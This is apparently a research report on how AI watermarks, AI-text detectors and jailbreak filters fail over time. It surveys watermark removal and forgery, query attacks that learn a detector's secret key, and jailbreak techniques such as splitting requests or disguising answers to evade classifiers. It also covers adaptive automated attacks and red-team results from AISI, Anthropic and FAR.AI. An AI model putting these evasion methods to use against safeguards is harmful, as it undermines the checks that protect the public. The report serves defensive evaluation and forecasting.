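An AI company may also recognise its own images without a watermark. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), Gemini identified all of its own test images even after researchers had removed the visible logo and neutralised SynthID. The paper attributes this to structural flaws in the images, but adds that neutralising SynthID probably made those flaws more obvious. This kind of backup is an ordinary classifier and has the same ageing problems as any other.

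*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing erased the Kirchenbauer and Unigram watermarks from every text in which the detector had originally found them. It also erased SynthID's text watermark from 58 of 59 texts. The SynthID result is probably a poor guide to Google's own version, because the test used a research toolkit's version that had detected only 20% of marked texts to begin with.

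These rates are far above the 10.5% that Harel-Canada and colleagues measured with small, step-by-step changes and a human check on quality. A paraphrase replaces much more of the wording at once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a strict version of their watermark would still be detectable in a 1,000-token text (z = 6.3) even if an opponent who knew the lists changed 200 tokens. They estimated that removing the mark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more, and a thorough paraphrase easily changes more than that.

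### Forging the mark onto real content

A forged watermark makes a genuine photograph look AI-made. A politician caught on camera could use one to dismiss the evidence, and a propagandist could use one to discredit a news agency's pictures.

How hard it is to forge a watermark depends on the watermark's design. In the PGID tests, standard detectors accepted nearly 100% of forged images as marked, though the improved detector accepted far fewer. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) tested watermarks for a different family of generators, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. Forgery worked there only in some tests that gave the attacker full access to the model's internals.

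*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that can forge a watermark using only one marked image and no access to the detector. Billions of marked images are in circulation, so a shortage of examples won't stop attackers.

Gowal and colleagues use two main defences. They train the encoder to produce a different pattern for each picture, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. Google can also store a compact fingerprint of each picture it generates and accept a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. This check is strong, but storage is expensive, and accidental matches become more common as the database grows.

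A genuine mark can also mislead people. SynthID marks pictures that AI has edited as well as those it has generated. If a newspaper used an AI tool to tidy the background of a real photograph, the detector would correctly find a mark, but readers might wrongly conclude the event never happened.

### Content that never carried a mark

In early 2025, most image generators did not use watermarks. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 of them and found that 19 (38%) added some kind of machine-readable mark and only eight added an invisible watermark. Nearly all of the ten companies that ran their own model and app marked their images, but only about a quarter of the other 40 systems did. The share of images with a mark was probably higher than 38%, because big companies' apps produce far more images than small developers' websites.

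The number of marked items has since grown quickly. SynthID had marked over 20 billion when Google added image checks to Gemini, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports more than 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026, and gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) gives the latest total, 180 billion in October. Between those last two totals, the number rose by more than half a billion a day. This doesn't show that coverage is improving, because the number of unmarked AI images may have grown faster.

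Open-weight models are the hardest to cover with watermarks, because anyone can download them and run them without SynthID's encoder, which is a separate program.

Coverage also depends on which marks a detector can read. Google acknowledged in *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* that when other companies started to use SynthID, Gemini could still recognise only Google's own content. Gemini could therefore miss another company's image even if the image carried an intact watermark.

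### SynthID in use

Google announced SynthID in August 2023. In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced a website for checking files, which Google at first opened only to selected journalists and researchers. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone site for the public. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site also recognises marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and that support for Apple's is coming.

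Google's SynthID watermark has already helped fact-checkers. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes used it to show that a viral picture of US Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed was AI-made. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark had survived repeated screenshots. In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID mark to trace a fake picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools, which the check could not have done before OpenAI adopted SynthID.

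Gemini's checks have been less reliable. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about an image the White House had posted. Gemini first said that Google's AI had altered the image, but the third time it said that Google's AI had not made it. In July, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that when users checked two files in the same chat, the result for the first affected the result for the second. In one case, Gemini failed to find a watermark in a video that definitely had one, because the user had first uploaded an unmarked image. Lead Stories suspects that the chatbot, rather than the watermark decoder, causes these errors. If so, checking files on a separate website should avoid the problem.

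That explanation doesn't cover every false alarm. In February 2026, the journalist Georg Berg (2026) reported to Google that SynthID's detector flagged genuine photographs after he edited them in Adobe Lightroom, a standard program for professionals. This was one person's report, but a more serious one followed.

On 21 October, two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) published an investigation into five images that politicians had shared. Google's detector had labelled all five "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Full Fact sensibly calls the images "apparently real", since someone might have edited a picture with AI without telling the politician who posted it.

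Five cases are too few to estimate a false positive rate. Rijo reports that false alarms happen "in very rare cases", according to the site's guidance, and that people make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's products. If half of those files are unmarked and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the rate Gowal and colleagues used in their tests, there will be about 500 false alarms a day. Full Fact's findings are therefore compatible with a very accurate detector, but they also show why such a detector may not be accurate enough for checking a politician's picture during a campaign.

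Google could respond quickly because it can update the decoder without changing the pictures. But if it raised the threshold, the detector now misses more marked files, so anyone relying on error rates from before the update should measure them again.

### Learning the secret from repeated queries

An attacker who can query a detector could submit many slightly different files and use the results to train a copy of the detector or work out the secret key. Someone who learned the lists behind a green-list watermark could remove the mark and forge it. Gowal and colleagues list these dangers for SynthID but don't report how often such attacks succeed.

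A leaked secret would be harder to fix than a successful removal. Google could release a new encoder, but billions of pictures would still carry the old mark. The decoder would have to either keep accepting that mark, which would let forgeries pass as genuine, or reject it, which would leave all those pictures unprotected.

According to Rijo, the public site requires users to sign in, limits daily checks, and forbids bulk checking by software in its terms. Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, which might help it notice someone submitting many near-copies.

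For an image, the site reports only whether it detected a mark. This is a useful precaution because a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, whereas an attacker could use a numerical score to see whether each small change was helping. For video and audio, the site also shows which segments carry the mark, so one upload can reveal much more.

Daily query limits slow an attack but don't make it impossible. Suppose it takes 100,000 queries to copy the detector and each account gets 50 a day. One account would need more than five years, but 200 accounts would need ten days. A forecaster would want to know both the limit and how easily Google can spot coordinated accounts.

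Query limits also don't stop attacks that need few queries. Erasing the Invisible allowed each team five scored attempts a day in each track, and teams made about nine submissions on average over the whole competition. The winners did most of their work on their own computers, using watermarked images they made themselves.

Opening the detector to the public probably shortens the watermark's useful life, though by less than one might expect. Gemini users had already checked files 50 million times by May 2026, so attackers had plenty of access before October. Google has also kept the decoder private, which matters more because, according to Gowal and colleagues, removal becomes particularly easy once an attacker has the model. The public can now find errors that Google missed, whereas a private detector might have kept mislabelling politicians' photographs for months. In Europe, companies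 may have little choice but to open their detectors, since the Commission's Code calls for free public detectors in most cases.

### Which failures people can forecast

Coverage is the easiest to forecast because it depends mostly on a few large companies that announce their plans in advance. Suppose companies that use SynthID make 60% of the AI images in circulation and lose four percentage points a year to unmarked open-weight models. Coverage would fall below half after two and a half years. If another company with a 15% share adopted SynthID now, the fall would take more than six years.

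Fact-checkers could measure the starting figure by recording, every few months, what share of confirmed fakes carried a readable watermark. They would need to confirm the fakes without relying on the watermark, because marked fakes are easier to catch and would otherwise inflate the share.

Watermark removal depends on attack research, which advances in jumps. The gap between 1.1% and 66.8% in a single paper shows how much the choice of attack matters, and nobody can predict when a better one will be found. A forecaster can reasonably expect that skilled people will be able to remove most image watermarks, but has much less basis for saying when ordinary users will have a reliable tool for doing so. Repeating the 2024 competition every year against the watermarks companies use would help a great deal.

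How often people try to forge a watermark depends on their incentives, which laboratory success rates don't measure. The reward for forgery grows as courts, platforms and voters come to trust the mark, so a long period with few attempts is weak evidence that the next year will have few. Key learning is even harder to forecast, because an attacker who learns the secret key has good reason not to reveal it. Public tests could keep showing that the watermark works for years after it has become useless against that attacker.

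## How jailbreak filters fail, measured in time and money

Because an attacker can keep trying, testers measure a jailbreak filter by how long a skilled person takes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of harmful requests) or by how much the search costs. Some models were jailbroken in ten minutes, while more than 1,700 hours of attempts on one recent filter produced no universal jailbreak.

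### The layers around a model

A model's first protection is its training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Filters are separate programs. An input filter screens the request, and an output filter screens the answer and can cut it off partway through. Some safeguards also try to detect and ban malicious users, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

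Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic has its model Claude write many examples of both kinds, translates some of them, rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the filters on the results. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, the company can add it to the constitution and generate new examples.

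The first version classified requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by scattering a request across harmless-looking material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. Anthropic replaced the input filter with one that checks both sides of the conversation together. The latest version also has a probe that checks the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so using both works better than using either alone.

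Failed attempts are risky for attackers when a company acts against accounts that set off its filter. When people tested the latest version of the filter, they made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. At the average pace of 114 attempts an hour, finding it would have taken about 3,400 attempts. If even one in a hundred of these set off the filter, the company would have about 34 chances to notice the account. An attacker could open new accounts, but that takes time and money.

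### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

In February 2025 Anthropic reported a test of its filters against 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the share of prompts that worked on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. This is good evidence that the filters stop familiar attacks, but the prompts were fixed in advance, so the test included no adaptive attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in something the model will read, such as an email. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

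The researchers mostly used automated attacks that work in a loop. A program proposes several attacks, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. This feedback makes the search much faster. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but a thief who could feel each dial click into place would need at most 40 tries.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
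|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Secret checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | Every case for one, 95% for the other |

One training-based defence had an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of prompt injections and 96% against an adaptive attack. A developer who tested only on the standard set would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

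The results for the four filters probably overstate what an outsider could do to a large company's filter. Nasr and colleagues tested them on prompt injections, not requests for weapons, and at least three of the four were small classifiers. The attacking program also received each filter's confidence score, which a company would normally keep private. However, human attackers needed less help. More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in a competition, often with little feedback. In the cases where the researchers compared the two, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

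Stricter thresholds wouldn't have solved the problem, because many of the successful injections read like ordinary office instructions. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

They set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A forecaster also needs to know how much effort breaking one takes.

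### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI has evaluated more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023 and has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tried to break. Its best-known result compares two models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the older model, and that attack got answers to 98% of harmful biological requests. The expert had to spend more than seven hours inventing an attack for the newer model, and it worked on 89% of requests. AISI's figure of a 40-fold increase in effort comes from this comparison.

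AISI's other comparisons show how much the time depends on what is being tested. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this work, gave the five-hour figure for the better-defended company in a talk (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Older and newer model, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological requests | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
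| Same model, other harmful requests and biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Model that anyone can download and well-defended private model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Two models are very few to base a trend on. AISI doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. Since recent models from different companies differed by a factor of ten, much of the 40-fold increase could reflect differences between companies rather than progress over six months.

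The seven hours also includes the work of discovering the attack, which the ten minutes leaves out because that attack was already public. If somebody published the newer attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it, until the company fixed the weakness. How long a filter stays useful therefore depends on both how long new attacks take to discover and how quickly the company finds and blocks them.

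Other features of the test make the improvement look smaller than it was. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders have made progress. If the testers had improved by the second test, an expert with the skills and tools used in the first test would have needed more than seven hours. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and his team is looking for better ones.

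AISI attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, the models' scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to jailbreak if it understands a language or code that its filter doesn't, which is the weakness behind the theorem of Ball and colleagues. A company's spending on its filters is therefore probably a better guide to how well its next model will be protected than the model's intelligence is.

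### Successive versions of one filter

Anthropic's published test results for several versions of its filters are the best public record of how one company's filters have changed. In the earliest test, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. However, the prototype wasn't practical because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power.

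The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. His criticism is fair because someone who already has most of the knowledge needed for a weapon might want only two or three answers. In later tests, Anthropic also counted attacks that answered more than five of eight questions.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude protected by the filters. The challenge was to get Claude to answer eight questions, and 339 people took part, working for about 3,700 hours over more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a technique that Anthropic judged to be universal. A second technique was borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and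 adapt the technique for some of the other questions.

The five days are a poor guide to how long the filter would last in use, because they depended on how many people took part and how hard they tried, and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. With a tenth as many participants, the same filter might have lasted the whole week. The total effort is more informative, but the 3,700 hours include everyone's time, and the successful participants may have needed only a small part of it.

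The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix any weakness it found.

For the later versions, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted an answer as harmful if it contained at least half the relevant detail that an unprotected model would give. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five questions, and universal if it got harmful answers to all eight.

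| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the prize programme, but other experts found some |
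| The same arrangement with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None in about 1,736 hours |

The rate fell from version to version, but the last figure is based on a single vulnerability. At the previous version's rate of 0.009 per 1,000, testers would expect to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the latest version is stronger. Even at the original rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time, if the attempts were independent. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes partway through the series.

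The fall in cost is much clearer. Anthropic's latest filter adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), down from 23.7% for the system it described in 2025. A company is more likely to keep a filter running on all its traffic if it is this cheap.

A filter can survive a large public test and still fail against better-equipped attackers. Participants in the prize programme made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage version without the probe and found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could happen to any filter with a "none found" result, including the latest version. Anthropic accepts that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

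A successful jailbreak may also get worse answers than an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. Guessing would score about 25%. Forecasters can't count on this loss lasting, because FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also tests safeguards, cites newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

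### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them automatically. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. In June and July 2026, they tried all 1,500 on the leading models of four companies.

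The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on eight requests per area and continued only if it worked on at least half. They tried the remaining combinations on another 24 requests, and then on the full set. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

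| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations that worked (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

For cyberattacks alone, finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This price assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so it is better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. An expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini.

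The conditions were nearly identical for the four models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the first stage with less reasoning than the other two, which should have made them slightly easier to break. That difference therefore can't explain why they did better.

The strong results for these two models apply only to fixed attacks, since none of the 1,500 combinations changed in response to what the model did. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost much more to run, and acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The retest of the 12 defences is good reason not to assume that a filter that stops fixed attacks will also stop adaptive ones.

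Even among fixed attacks, the test covered only a tiny sample of the more than 100 million ways to combine the techniques. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, there would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The expert's 500 combinations failed, which makes that many working jailbreaks less likely but doesn't rule out a few thousand.

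The scoring also favoured the models. People who checked a sample of the responses found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. Those misses probably weren't spread evenly, since hundreds of attacks on Grok and Gemini passed the 75% mark needed to count as universal. If they had been, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would have scored only about 69%. Still, some attacks that narrowly failed may deserve to count, and an attack that worked on half the requests would never count. FAR.AI presents its results as a lower bound, and it has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards based on the same attacks.

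### How long the protection lasts

Some companies' filters now resist attacks for much longer than they did in 2024. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also resisted every combination that FAR.AI tried. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on several layers of defence, which Anthropic began using in May 2025 and OpenAI that July.

Safeguards don't always improve from one release to the next. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A single forecast for Grok's safeguards would therefore have been right for some subjects and wrong for others.

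Nobody has shown that any filter is unbreakable, and testing can't show it because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can at most fail to break the defence. Davies thinks the field is a long way from stopping dedicated attackers and expects attacks to become more complex. The evidence so far fits that view. Well-funded filters have increased the time and skill an attack requires, but the best testers have usually broken them eventually. This could change, but forecasters don't yet have an example of a filter that has withstood years of expert attack.

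A company can repair a filter that it runs on its own computers, but users of an open-weight model can switch off the filter and cheaply remove the model's training to refuse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, which covers the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded, so a published jailbreak will work on them indefinitely. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of that model to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard.

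Open-weight models also limit how long an unbroken filter stays useful. In December 2025, AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind the best private models. Suppose a private model first becomes able to help with some dangerous task in January, and its filter never fails. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model will be able to give the same help between May and September, and anyone will be able to run it without a filter. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare other defences.

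## What people predicted and what happened

In October 2017, the research firm Gartner (2017) predicted that by 2020 the creation of fake content with AI would "outpace" AI's ability to detect it. In the same press release, one of its vice presidents said that detection already lagged behind. So the prediction was already true when Gartner published it, unless "outpace" meant something else that Gartner never explained.

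Many later forecasts are just as hard to check. Only three were clear enough to test and had deadlines that have since passed. All three are from 2019 and concern deepfake videos, and their deadlines proved too early.

### Human eyes and software

Hao Li, a University of Southern California computer scientist known for making convincing deepfakes, made two of those forecasts two days apart. On 18 September 2019 he told a conference at MIT that deepfakes would be perfect in two to three years. MIT Technology Review's *The world's top deepfake artist* quotes him as saying, "There will be no way to tell if it's real or not." On 20 September he told CNBC that everyday people would be able to make "perfectly real" deepfakes in six to twelve months. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Half A Year to a Year Away From 'Perfectly Real' Deepfakes* (2019) gives the date of that interview.

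According to Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer*, Li changed the estimate because deepfakes were getting more attention and Zao, a Chinese app that puts users' faces into film scenes, had become popular. But Li had already discussed Zao, which came out on 30 August, at the MIT conference. He cut his estimate by at least half with no obvious new information, which suggests that neither estimate was very firm.

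Li predicted that deepfakes would fool software as well as people. TechSpot (2019) reports that he told CNBC there would soon be "no way that we can actually detect" them. WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* quotes him as saying in October that even "the best possible algorithm" couldn't tell a perfect deepfake from a real video. The deadline for the shorter forecast passed in September 2020 at the latest, and the deadline for the longer one in September 2022. In 2026, BitMind's video detector was unreliable on videos from recent generators, but it still did far better than guessing.

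In TheWrap's *Deepfake Videos Could Become Undetectable Within the Next 2 Years, Experts Say*, Siwei Lyu, who helped devise the blinking test, made the narrower forecast that deepfakes would probably be undetectable to the naked eye within two years. The article is undated, but it mentions a deepfake bill that Senator Ben Sasse introduced "in December". That was December 2018, so Lyu was speaking in early 2019 and the two years ended in early 2021.

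In January 2026, Lyu wrote that synthetic media had improved dramatically during 2025 and that ordinary people could no longer tell it from authentic recordings in many everyday situations, such as low-resolution video calls. By this account, his earlier forecast was right about the direction but four or five years too early. Nobody seems to have measured what share of deepfakes fooled viewers in early 2021, so this assessment depends on Lyu's own impressions.

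News reports confused forecasts about detection by the naked eye with forecasts about all detection. TheWrap's headline didn't mention the naked eye, so Lyu seemed to have predicted the end of all detection. Futurism's article added the naked eye to what Li had said at MIT, so Li seemed to have predicted only the end of detection by eye.

People will probably lose the ability to spot deepfakes before software does. Isaac King, who runs the Manifold betting question *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030?*, argues that most of the money goes into fooling people, because hardly anyone except fraudsters and cyberattackers needs a video that fools a detector. Another user replied that generators that succeed at one will probably succeed at the other. The evidence so far fits King's view better, but detectors do lose accuracy when better generators arrive, which partly supports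 the reply.

Lyu also testified to a US congressional committee in September 2019, six days after Li's CNBC interview. In his written statement, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, Lyu (2019) said the world was "on the cusp" of cheap deepfakes that looked just like real videos. He gave no date and added that things might turn out less severe than he and others predicted. He also warned that detectors had done well on benchmarks but that nobody had tested them on real-life deepfakes. The Deepfake Detection Challenge confirmed this was a serious problem less than a year later, when the winning detector classified only about 65% of the hidden videos correctly.

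### Frozen and maintained detectors

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it said it expected that detecting synthetic text would be a "long-term challenge". OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on without other evidence.

"Long-term challenge" is vague, but that August OpenAI had said it thought a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. Seven years later, detectors come close to that only on human writing. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged no human texts but caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 98.5%, and mixed texts are harder, so OpenAI's prediction was right by its own standard.

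In November 2019, the company also predicted that detection would keep getting harder as models grew. This prediction has held up less well than its first. The company had found that text from larger models was harder to classify, and that detectors gave more accurate results when trained on a larger model's text.

The second finding turned out to matter more. OpenAI's 2019 detector did very badly in Jabarian and Imas's audit, but the detectors Nakajima and Mizuno trained for individual recent models typically caught nearly all of those models' rewrites. OpenAI's prediction therefore fits detectors that aren't updated, but so far it has been wrong about ones retrained for new models. Neither result isolates the effect of model size, because companies also changed much else about their models over those years.

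In the best-known argument of 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues wrote that more advanced models "can potentially" bring AI text closer to human text, and that reliable detection would become harder in such cases. They gave no date. People often retell this as a much stronger prediction, that better models will make AI text undetectable. Results from 2026 suggest that AI and human text are still far apart in the collections that researchers have tested. This is evidence against the popular version but can't refute the original, which would be compatible with a decline in detection that starts in 2035.

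Sadasivan and colleagues also noted, in a less famous part of the same paper, that a trained detector must be retrained on every newly released model to stay reliable. This proved accurate in the later Nakajima and Mizuno tests, where detectors trained on older models missed about three quarters of GPT-5's rewrites.

### One evasion and general failure

In January 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised schools not to rely on detectors in the long term because a "determined person" would get around them (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*). He also said that perfect detection was fundamentally impossible (Business Insider, *CEO of ChatGPT maker responds to schools' plagiarism concerns*, 2023). Less than two weeks later OpenAI released its own classifier and warned in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that nobody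 could reliably detect all AI-written text. These were safe claims, because almost any detector misses something and a determined person can get around most safeguards.

By September, after withdrawing the classifier, OpenAI had taken a much stronger position. On its advice page for teachers, it answered the question of whether AI detectors work with "In short, no." The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted this with approval in *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2023), and added that he didn't think the detectors would win "this arms race".

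Researchers had shown by then that evasion could work very well. Sadasivan and colleagues ran passages of about 300 tokens through an AI paraphraser up to five times in a row. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of watermarked passages that a detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. For OpenAI's 2019 classifier, the detection rate fell from 100% to 60%. Human raters gave 89% of the reworded passages a high score for grammar or general quality.

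Whether such an attack makes a detector useless depends on how many people use it. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts, but 27% after an automated search for evasive wording. If one author in ten used that search, Pangram would still catch 89% of the AI abstracts overall, and if half did, it would catch about 62%. A journal might be satisfied with 89%, but a company screening for requests about weapons couldn't be, because it has to worry most about the few people who try hardest to evade detection.

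OpenAI's "no" was a fair description of its own product, but it was wrong as a general statement about detectors by August 2025, when Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram caught nearly all unedited AI text with very few false alarms. By September 2026, OpenAI had softened the answer in *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* to "not in our experience", and added that it can't comment on the usefulness of other developers' tools. In 2023, OpenAI also wrote on that page that detectors could not "yet" identify AI content accurately. It has since deleted the "yet", which makes that claim stronger.

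Brad Templeton made the opposite forecast in a comment on Schneier's post. He argued that a student who hands in an AI essay has to fool today's detector and any detector that someone might run on it in later years. Fear of being caught later is enough to deter the student. Nakajima and Mizuno's results support the technical part of this argument, because detectors that at first missed GPT-5's rewrites caught nearly all of them after retraining. But a university would have to keep the essays, check them again and be willing to punish people years later.

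### The optimists

Optimists have been about as vague as pessimists, and they have tended to assume that someone would put a working method into use.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed a watermark for text while working at OpenAI. He described it in a lecture in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, and posted the text of the lecture on his blog on 28 November (Aaronson, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*; date from Aaronson (2022), *Archive for November, 2022*). He said that "a few hundred tokens" seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal, according to ZME Science's *Can digital watermarks prevent AI-generated plagiarism*. Search Engine Journal also quotes him as saying that the watermark could be "defeated with enough effort", for example by having another AI paraphrase the text.

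Later research on similar watermarks supported both statements. But the watermark didn't help teachers, because OpenAI didn't release it. In January 2025, Aaronson was still explaining in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* how the company could offer a website for checking text. He said OpenAI had always been "leery" of this because attackers might use the website too.

This also means that nobody has been able to test one of Altman's forecasts, if it was about OpenAI's text watermark. He said in the January 2023 interview that watermarks could become irrelevant within a few months of release. If he meant watermarks in general, he was wrong, since fact-checkers were still using Google's SynthID image watermark successfully three years after its launch.

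In the same month, Tom Goldstein, a watermark researcher at the University of Maryland, announced on Twitter that he and his colleagues had detected a watermark in just 23 words with 99.999999999994% confidence, Digital Trends reports. This means that unmarked text would show a watermark signal that strong about six times in a hundred trillion. The result is impressive for one unaltered passage, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for the chance of catching a cheating student. If a student has the passage reworded, it may carry no more of the signal than ordinary writing does.

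The press also read too much into results for the text detector Binoculars. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Who wrote that?*, Binoculars' creators reported that it caught over 90% of AI samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%, but cautioned strongly against using it without human supervision. Business Insider nevertheless reported that it "may have solved the problem of false positives for student writing". Nakajima and Mizuno's tests allowed a much higher false positive rate, 1%, yet Binoculars caught only 2.5% of the abstracts rewritten by the typical model. The creators tested quite different texts, so their figures may still be accurate for those.

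Officials based policy on their optimism. Indicator describes a "grand bargain" in which AI companies may build what they like as long as they help people recognise the output. In commitments to the Biden White House, companies promised "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for images, video and audio. The commitments are now defunct, and it isn't obvious how anyone would have judged whether a watermark was robust. In a small test by Indicator, Google's Gemini recognised all ten of its own images after light editing, but failed on one that a student had heavily cropped and distorted. Whether that counts as robust depends on how much editing a watermark is supposed to survive.

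In *Will AI Ever Be Truly Undetectable?*, published on 15 April 2026, the detector company Pangram made forecasts for the next five years. It predicted that AI text will not become undetectable, that tools for disguising it will stop improving, and that detectors will recognise text from models they haven't trained on. The version of Pangram then on sale fell short of the last prediction, missing most of the abstracts that GPT-5.4, released six weeks earlier, wrote for Ren and colleagues.

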